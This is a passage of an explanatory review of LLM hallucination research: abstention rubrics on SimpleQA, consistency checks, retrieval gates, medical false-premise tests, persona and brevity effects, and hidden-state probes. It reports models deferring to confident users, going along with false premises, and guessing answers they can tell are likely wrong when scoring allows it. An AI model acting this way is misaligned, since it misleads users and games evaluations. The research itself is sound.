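Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the instructions for their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The models ran on default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

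The model saw only the question in the "closed rubric" condition, and also saw the credit for abstaining in the "open rubric" condition. The researchers used four levels of credit, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a check that compares two answers from the same model. The table shows net scores.

| Net score | Question only | Penalty of 1 stated | Question only, two-sample check | Penalty of 1 stated, two-sample check |
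|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's net score, by between 3 and 20 points. Grok 4 gained the most. Without the rubric, it gave about 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its 20-point gain means it gave at least 20 fewer with the rubric, unless the rubric also turned some wrong answers into right ones. The net score alone doesn't show how many right answers the models lost.

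The experiment did not include a plain "if unsure, say so" instruction for comparison, so part of the gain may come from mentioning abstention at all. But the models abstained more as the stated credit for abstaining rose, so the size of the credit must have some effect.

That effect was too small at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the two-sample check, all four models scored below zero, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 also means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. If the models had followed the rule and estimated their confidence accurately, each answer would have had a better than 75% chance of being right. They were therefore overconfident, did not fully apply the rule, or both.

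### Comparing two answers

In the two-sample check, the model answers the question twice, independently. The same model then reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the system abstains. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use similar consistency checks with more samples.

For the runs without a stated penalty, the share of right answers and the net score are enough to calculate how many answers were wrong and how many the system withheld.

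| Per 100 questions, no penalty stated | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| GPT-5 with check | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Grok 4 with check | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only 14% of the right answers from the first two and 27% from Grok 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions, it removed a third of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. The check was far more selective than the blank-answer instruction was with the nine open models, although the models and questions differ.

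For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check without a stated penalty also beat the stated penalty without the check. The two methods scored about the same for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is wider with a penalty of 3. A model that sees only the question can't adjust its answers to the penalty, so the same answers can be rescored. Gemini 3 Pro then gets about 34 points with the check and GPT-5 about zero, while both scored below zero when the penalty was stated without the check. Comparing two answers directly is apparently a better guide to their reliability than the model's own judgment of whether it is 75% sure.

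Adding the rubric to the check raised the net score by another 2 to 5 points, so the two methods overlap but are not interchangeable. The check requires two answers and a comparison for every question, whereas the rubric only lengthens the prompt slightly.

Kalai and colleagues were mainly interested in how the rubric affects developers' incentives. Without it, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it, even though it prevents most of the errors in three of the four models. With the rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the models were instructed never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The gain of 1 or 2 points at that penalty is therefore weak evidence about abstention.

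### When the supplied text lacks the answer

Many products give a model documents and ask it to answer from them. An instruction to abstain may work better in these products, because the model can check whether the documents contain the answer instead of judging whether its weights do.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested such an instruction on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, all fairly old OpenAI models. The test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the supplied text contained the answer. The model should abstain in the other four, where the text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but did not address the question, or the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

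The system prompt told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Hintsanen compared this with a "gate", a separate program that blocks doubtful answers. It averages three numbers between 0 and 1:

- how far three sampled answers agree
- how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded
- what share of the answer's words appear in the supplied text

If the average is below 0.45, the gate replaces the answer with an abstention. A combined system blocks an answer if either the model or the gate abstains.

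| Wrong answers (% of 50 questions) | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

With the two GPT-4o models, the instruction removed every wrong answer, 19 from one and 15 from the other. It also made each model abstain on one of the ten questions it could answer, which Hintsanen reports as 10% over-cautious abstention. One in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so this study gives only a very rough estimate of how often the instruction stops a model from answering questions it could answer.

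The gate failed mainly when sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered seven of these ten questions. Each model picked one side and kept to it, so its sampled answers agreed and their words appeared in the text, which kept the average above the limit. The instruction caught all these cases, presumably because the model could read the contradiction in the text.

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but the evidence is thin. For the two GPT-4o models, the combined system did no better than the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it prevented one more error in 50 questions. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question.

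The main evidence for the gate is a second test, which used 100 TruthfulQA questions and no supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 of them, while both GPT-4o models followed it on all 100. The gate blocked between 98 and 100 answers from each model. But without a supplied text, the third number is always zero, so an answer passes only if the other two add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. The test also counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that always abstained would have had a perfect score. The test does show that a weaker model may fail to follow an instruction that stronger models follow.

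Hintsanen used only one wording of the instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a more detailed prompt on far more questions and found a similar benefit, without a significant rise in needless abstentions.

### Invented diseases in medical questions

A question can also contain a falsehood that the model should point out. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment on this, which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published in August 2025. They wrote fictional patient scenarios, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading language models. They then repeated the experiment with a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate.

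Without the caution, the models routinely explained the invented term in confident detail, in up to 83% of cases according to Medical Economics (2025). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the caution cut the errors "nearly in half". Respan, an AI vendor, reports a smaller overall reduction of about a third, from 65.9% without the caution to 44.2% with it, across 300 scenarios and six models. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, did not help.

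*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to GPT-5. According to OwnYourAI, another vendor, GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 65% of cases without a cautionary prompt and 7.67% with one. Without the prompt, it was more easily misled than GPT-4o, which Respan puts at 53%. The prompt prevented nearly nine tenths of GPT-5's errors, so the model must already have been able to recognize most of the invented terms.

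These tests measure deference to the user as well as ignorance. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) examines how overemphasizing helpfulness can lead a model to go along with false medical information. Telling such a model "if you are not sure, say so" might do little, because it may not register any uncertainty. A warning about the input, however, removes the reason to defer.

The tests also don't measure how often the caution makes models doubt real diseases and medical tests, because every scenario contained an invented term. Most hospital records presumably contain no invented diseases. Suppose ten of 1,000 records do. A caution that lowers the error rate from 66% to 44% would prevent about two errors among those ten. If it also made the model question a genuine detail in 5% of the other records, it would cause about 50 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly a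 doctor can dismiss a false alarm and how dangerous the two errors would have been.

### Does the caution come from the prompt or from training?

One view is that a prompt brings out caution that a model already has. The best evidence is a further test by Kalai and colleagues, who gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions with and without a statement that errors carry no penalty.

| GPT-5-mini, percent of questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
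|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| No penalty for errors stated | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

A sentence in the prompt telling GPT-5-mini that it could guess freely nearly eliminated its abstentions. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100. If its other answers stayed the same, it got 9% of these additional questions right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer. GPT-5-mini could therefore identify fairly well which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but it gave them anyway when the prompt allowed guessing.

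Claude Opus 4.5 responded in the same way but less strongly. When told to guess, it answered 46% of the questions correctly instead of 37%. The effect of the caution on GPT-5 in the medical test also fits this view, since a single prompt can't teach a model which diseases exist.

The opposing view is that only training and evaluation can make a model cautious. OpenAI argues that a few extra tests that reward uncertainty are not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. The training experiments by Shi and colleagues strongly support this view. Every question came with the same instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate, but three of the four models usually followed it on unanswerable problems only if their training had included such problems.

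Both views can be right, because to abstain well a model must both distinguish its likely errors from its likely successes and set the right confidence threshold for answering. A prompt can clearly move the threshold, but none of these experiments shows that it improves the model's ability to tell likely errors from successes, which probably depends on training. GPT-5-mini had much of this ability, but by default it answered too often when each wrong answer loses one point. It got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, for a net score of about −5, slightly worse than abstaining on everything.

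A developer can partly correct a badly placed threshold without retraining the model. One way is to try several stated thresholds on questions with known answers, score the results with the penalty that suits the product, and keep the threshold that scores best. The developer may have to write 95% in the prompt to get the behavior that a 75% threshold should produce. Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that some models will still score below zero at high penalties, whatever threshold the prompt states. In that case the developer needs a separate check on the answers or a better-trained model.

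## How do role, tone, length and source instructions affect accuracy?

Most instructions in a typical system prompt don't concern uncertainty, but they can still change how often the model is right. For example, a developer may ask for short answers to save money, tell the model that it is a physician, or restrict it to the company's own documents. The way a user phrases a question can also affect accuracy.

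### Short answers and false premises

The AI testing company Giskard runs a benchmark called Phare, which includes questions that treat claims from satirical news stories and misleading forum posts as true, such as "What was the name of the first canine president of the US?" A model fails if it names a dog and passes if it answers that there was no such president or that it has no information about one.

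*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) put such questions to 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Some prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user." Others asked for a concise answer, or one "in a few words". The short-answer prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, with drops of up to 20 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones, according to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%. Each model gave only about 440 answers under each kind of prompt, so the test could easily miss a drop of less than about six points.

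Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to the length of a proper correction. To correct a false premise, a model has to point out the mistake, explain it and supply the accurate information. In only a few words, it can either give a false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the graders accepted a bare denial, and "There was no such president" is only five words. The form of the question may matter too, since the expected answer is a name and a request for a few words makes a bare name the most natural reply. A short answer also gives a model less text in which to recall facts that would expose the mistake in the question, and none of these models reasoned in writing beforehand. One could test these explanations by asking for brief answers "unless the question contains a mistake".

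When the premise of a question is true, a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong, as Fan and colleagues' test on legal cases showed, so long answers are not safer in general. Asking for brevity is riskiest in products whose users often hold mistaken beliefs.

### Users who sound sure

Phare also tests whether models correct urban legends, pseudoscience and other false claims. Le Jeune and colleagues varied the user's tone from unsure ("Could it be true that...") to very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models corrected confident users significantly less often, with accuracy falling by up to 15%.

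| Significantly worse with | Models |
|---|---|
| Short-answer prompts and confident users | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
| Short-answer prompts only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Confident users only | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original version) |
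| Neither | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models held up against confident users but did worse when asked for short answers, so the two weaknesses probably have different causes. Dora suggests that models defer to confident users because developers train them on human ratings, which favor agreeable answers. A developer could train this tendency away and still have a model that is less accurate when asked for a short answer.

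The 15% probably reflects more than tone. In all the unsure wordings, the user asks for the model's opinion of the claim, but in some of the very confident ones, such as "You know, ...", the user asks nothing. Others add apparent evidence, such as a mention of friends who are research scientists. A model might correct a false claim less often simply because the user didn't ask whether it was true.

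Users can also mislead a model without sounding confident. In an experiment described in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, researchers asked chatbots about film scenes that often did not exist, for example "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" A follow-up nudge increased agreement with the false claim by 28%. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time.

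Giskard added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the second edition of its benchmark in December 2025. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that these models were better than others at debunking false claims that users stated outright, but just as likely to go along with a false premise hidden in a question. The announcement has no new results on length or tone, so the table may not apply to current models. Giskard now lists about 2,800 public and 6,000 private samples for its hallucination tests, enough to repeat both comparisons.

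### Does it help to call the model an expert?

Telling a model "You are a physician" could plausibly make it draw on more reliable parts of its training text, although it adds no medical facts. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Principled Personas* with nine open models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. An expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

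A general role, such as "expert in biology", brought no significant average gain in accuracy. Roles written for the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question about ancient Crete, brought a significant but small gain of about 0.8 percentage points for each step from a broad to a narrower specialty.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than expertise raised it. When the researchers gave the models a name or a favorite color, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual effect because it is the worst result from 12 names or six colors, and one of them will look bad by chance alone. However, a separate analysis of all the names and colors also found a significant average drop. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion weights.

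Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate test, Mistral 7B worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert. The researchers suggest that a role makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recall, though they did not test this directly.

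The two studies may disagree because their roles differed in how closely they fit the questions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason wrote expert roles for broad categories such as STEM and the humanities, while the most helpful roles in the earlier study each matched a single question. Neither study shows whether a role makes a model more willing to guess, because both counted correct answers but not abstentions.

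*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the prompt "You are a physician". It tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, law, finance, science and technology. One condition used a simple role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and another used a detailed role that software had chosen to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5.

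| Average score | No role | Simple role | Detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |

The roles made answers sound more expert without making them more accurate. In medicine, the detailed roles raised the overall score from 4.39 to 4.46, but that score also includes depth, safety and other qualities. A patient who judges an answer by how professional it sounds could trust a false one more. The evidence is limited to one fairly old model and one AI judge, but it gives no reason to expect an expert role to reduce hallucinations.

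### What instructions about sources change

A developer can also tell a model to answer only from a supplied text, so that it doesn't have to recall the answer. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, recommend wording such as "Do not include any information not present in the input text." They did not measure the effect of this sentence on its own. In Hintsanen's small test, a similar instruction to abstain worked well when the text lacked the answer.

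An answer that is faithful to its source can still be false, for example if an employee handbook lists 20 days of vacation but the company has since raised this to 25. An instruction to use only the source may even stop the model from giving a correct answer it learned in training. If the handbook doesn't mention vacation, the model should abstain, but it may instead give a typical figure based on its training.

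Models also misread or go beyond texts that do contain the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and GPT-5 69.6% on the part of a Google benchmark that tests how well answers keep to a supplied text (grounding), according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

Asking the model to copy out relevant passages before it answers should reduce some of these errors, because the model can draw on the exact words right before the answer. A simple program can also check whether each quotation appears in the text, but it can't check whether the quotation supports the answer. For example, a model might correctly quote "Employees receive 20 days of vacation" and miss a later page that gives part-time staff only ten.

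If telling a model to begin with "According to Wikipedia" helps, it does so by steering the model toward wording that resembles Wikipedia's, since the instruction supplies no text from the source. In 2023, Orion Weller and colleagues found that such phrases made models reproduce more text from Wikipedia, measured by how many short strings of characters in the output also occur there. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a sentence can match Wikipedia almost word for word and still have the wrong date.

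The phrase "according to" can also make an invented story seem credible by attributing it to a real publication. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one answer began "According to reports from Le Monde and other news outlets" and described a secret agreement with Italy that does not exist. Nobody had told the model to name a source, so an attribution is not evidence that the model has one.

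Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated July 12, 2024, instructed the model that when users asked for information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", it should end its answer with a warning that it might hallucinate. If the model cited articles or books, it also had to tell users that it had no access to search or a database and that they should check the citations.

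The wording fits Kalai and colleagues' result on facts that appear only once in the training data. But a model can't count how often a fact appears online and can only estimate this from how obscure the topic seems. The warning also comes after the answer, so it makes a false answer less misleading but doesn't prevent it.

### Can one separate prompt errors from model errors?

If a false answer disappears when a developer rewrites the prompt, it is tempting to blame the prompt, and to blame the model if the answer stays. Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to turn this into a measurement. They gave five open models the same tasks with five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with worked examples, a clear instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading question. Their first measure, prompt sensitivity, is

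PS = (1/n) Σ |H(P, M) − H̄(M)|

where H(P, M) is model M's hallucination rate with prompt P, H̄(M) is its average over all the prompts, and n is the number of prompts. If a model's rates with three prompts are 20%, 30% and 40%, its average is 30%, and its prompt sensitivity is (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or 6.7 percentage points. The second measure, model variability (MV), keeps the prompt fixed and applies the same calculation across models.

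Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a model's hallucinations "prompt-dominant" if PS is high and MV is low, and "model-dominant" if PS is low and MV is high. If both are high, the origin is mixed. If both are low, the errors are unclassified and may be due to chance.

| Model | PS | MV | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
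| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |

These figures do not support the division. MV is defined for a prompt because it compares several models on that prompt, but the table gives one value for each model. The cutoffs between high and low are the medians, 0.079 and 0.057, so some models will count as high even if all the differences are tiny. Mistral 7B is below both cutoffs and should be unclassified, not mixed.

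The paper's reporting is also inconsistent. It gives hallucination rates for GPT-4 but lists GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate. It reports rates of 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for step-by-step prompts, but elsewhere calls the effect of prompt type weak. Some of that 20-point gap may come from false hints in the vague group, such as "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", rather than from any benefit of reasoning.

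The main problem with PS is that it compares overall rates and ignores which questions the model gets wrong. Better data would not fix this. Suppose a model fails the first 50 of 100 questions with one prompt and the other 50 with another. Its rate is 50% both times, so its prompt sensitivity is zero, even though every error depends on the prompt. Researchers would have to test each question with many prompts, and repeat each prompt several times, to distinguish errors caused by wording from errors caused by chance.

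An error that disappears when the prompt changes also depends on the model. The same request for brevity made Gemini 1.5 Pro much less accurate but made no significant difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most such errors require both a prompt that encourages them and a model that is susceptible to it, so a developer can often prevent them by changing either one.

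## Do a model's hidden states show that an answer is wrong?

Repeated sampling and self-questioning assess an answer using the text a model produces. A probe checks the hidden states behind that text for signs of error, so it can flag a doubtful answer without the model generating a second one. In the 2024 tests of semantic entropy, a probe did clearly worse than that method. Later probes have scored higher, though on other models and questions, partly because researchers found more informative hidden states to probe.

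### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher:

1. asks the model many questions with known answers and keeps its responses
2. labels each response right or wrong
3. records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token of each response
4. fits a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state
5. tests the classifier on questions left out of step 4

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong:

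p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and so on. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the fitted values are w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −1. A response with h = (2, −1) has a total of 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, so p = 1/(1 + e^−1.1) = 0.75. A response with h = (0.5, 1) has a total of 0.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −1.1, so p = 0.25. If one plots the two numbers on a graph, a straight line separates the responses with p above 0.5 from the rest, which is why researchers call this a linear probe.

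Fitting chooses the weights that minimize the total loss on the labeled responses. A wrong answer adds −ln p to the loss and a right one adds −ln(1 − p). The response with p = 0.75 adds 0.29 if it is wrong and 1.39 if it is right.

In a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, a hidden state has about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each number, so it can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 responses, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the responses used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence that it can detect wrong answers, and researchers must judge it by its score on held-out questions. They also usually penalize large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples.

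Labeling answers is the laborious part of training a probe. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) automated the labeling of about 15,000 answers by LLaMA-2-7B to questions about supplied passages. Another language model produced their main labels by judging whether the passage supported each answer, so the probes also learned that model's mistakes. Running a trained probe takes very little time. The slowest in this study took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while LLaMA-2-7B took about 4.3 seconds to write one.

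### The first probes

Anthropic's *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (2022), which introduced P(True), also examined whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Unlike P(True), which applies to a particular answer, P(IK) is therefore the same whether the model then answers correctly or not.

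Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe called SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations") on individual statements. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote true sentences from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as 34. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token. SAPLMA is a small neural network with three layers, so its decision boundary can be curved.

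Azaria and Mitchell always tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic. Half the sentences were false, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, an early open model, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. When they gave OPT a few labeled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, accuracy was only 54%.

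With Llama 2, the probe was right on 92% of sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect this is because the training text covers cities more fully. Their main results are somewhat inflated because they chose the best of five layers using the test sentences. The last layer scored 64% with OPT and 71% with Llama 2. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses SAPLMA, avoids this inflation by choosing the layer on separate data.

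SAPLMA did less well on sentences the model had written itself, which is the case that matters for catching hallucinations. On 245 factual claims written by OPT, the probe using the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%. It rated about 70% of the claims as true, although only about half were. Raising the cut-off for "true" improved accuracy to 71%.

Both methods need someone to supply the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a direction for truth in the hidden states without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two copies, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". Exactly one copy is true. The researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for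 "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then search for weights that minimize

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" copies are true. The left term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The right term is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which rules out answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

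Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage further wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of the probe on its hidden states. UnifiedQA's hidden states therefore still contained information about the right answers when its output was less reliable.

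The loss has no term for truth, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss equally well by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the others, has a loss of zero.

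This also happened in practice when the researchers tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about whether a film review was positive. The unlabeled methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, but often sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. These methods seem to find whatever property is most prominent in the hidden states, which may not be truth. Training with labels reduces the problem because it favors only properties that correlate with correctness, but several properties can correlate with it.

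### Where in the answer the signal lies

Early probes mostly used the last token of a text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes work better on the words that give the answer. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers had another language model pick out these words, then trained linear probes at different positions in responses from four models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

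| AUROC | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest raw token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
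| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The table covers versions of both models trained to follow instructions. The probe at the exact answer did best in every column, but its lead over the model's raw token scores ranged from 0.21 for Mistral on mathematics to 0.04 for Llama on TriviaQA. The raw scores need no training data, so a developer might reasonably skip the probe where its lead is as small as the latter.

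Orgad and colleagues then used the probe to choose between answers. They sampled 30 responses to each question and took the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. This improved Mistral 7B's overall accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a set of common-sense questions. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

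The gains in those groups look larger than they are because the researchers grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Where the model's usual answer is wrong, any method that sometimes picks a different one can only do better. The overall improvement does not have this problem, and it shows that a model can produce a wrong answer more often than the right one even when its hidden states indicate the right one. The researchers present this as a way to diagnose errors rather than fix them, and a probe cannot choose the right answer if it is not among the 30.

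### Long answers and invented names

A page of medical advice may contain dozens of claims to check, rather than the single answer in a trivia response. Sampling methods need a lot of computation for such long texts because they have to regenerate and compare them. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) instead applied a small probe to a single response. On open models with up to 405 billion weights, the probe performed about as well as methods that need many samples, with up to 100 times less computation.

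The probes also worked on text written by other models. A smaller open model processes the text, and the probe uses that model's hidden states. A developer could therefore check a closed model's output without access to its hidden states.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates, places and citations as the model generates them. The probes score every token with the logistic formula, using a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Each item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

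To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers on many topics, including famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it found support. These answers and a set of trivia questions gave about 25,000 training examples. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Entropy in the table is the model's uncertainty about the next token.

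| AUROC | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no medical conversations or mathematics problems. Their advantage was largest on long answers, where the measures of uncertainty did poorly. A probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers.

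The last row comes from probes trained together with small additions to the model's weights. Adding these weights improves detection but can also change what the model writes. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training with a penalty on changes to the output kept almost all of the gain, with an AUROC of 0.890 compared with 0.894 without the penalty.

The linear probe catches 65% of the invented names in the 70B model's long factual answers when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 100 names, 20 of them invented, it would flag 13 invented names and 8 real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. The method also has trouble with false links between real things, such as a real drug credited to the wrong company, because neither name is invented.

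Errors in the labels make all these figures less certain. In a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure caught 81% of them but marked 16% of the unchanged names as unsupported. At those rates, if 30% of the names in a text were invented, nearly a third of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. The probe may also have learned to flag names that are merely hard to find on the web.

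These probes, too, worked on text from other models, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The signal therefore can't consist only of hesitation while writing, because the model reading the text didn't write it. Probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models state true facts that the smaller model reading them hasn't stored. This limits the use of a small open model to check a large closed one.

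### Does a more complex probe do better?

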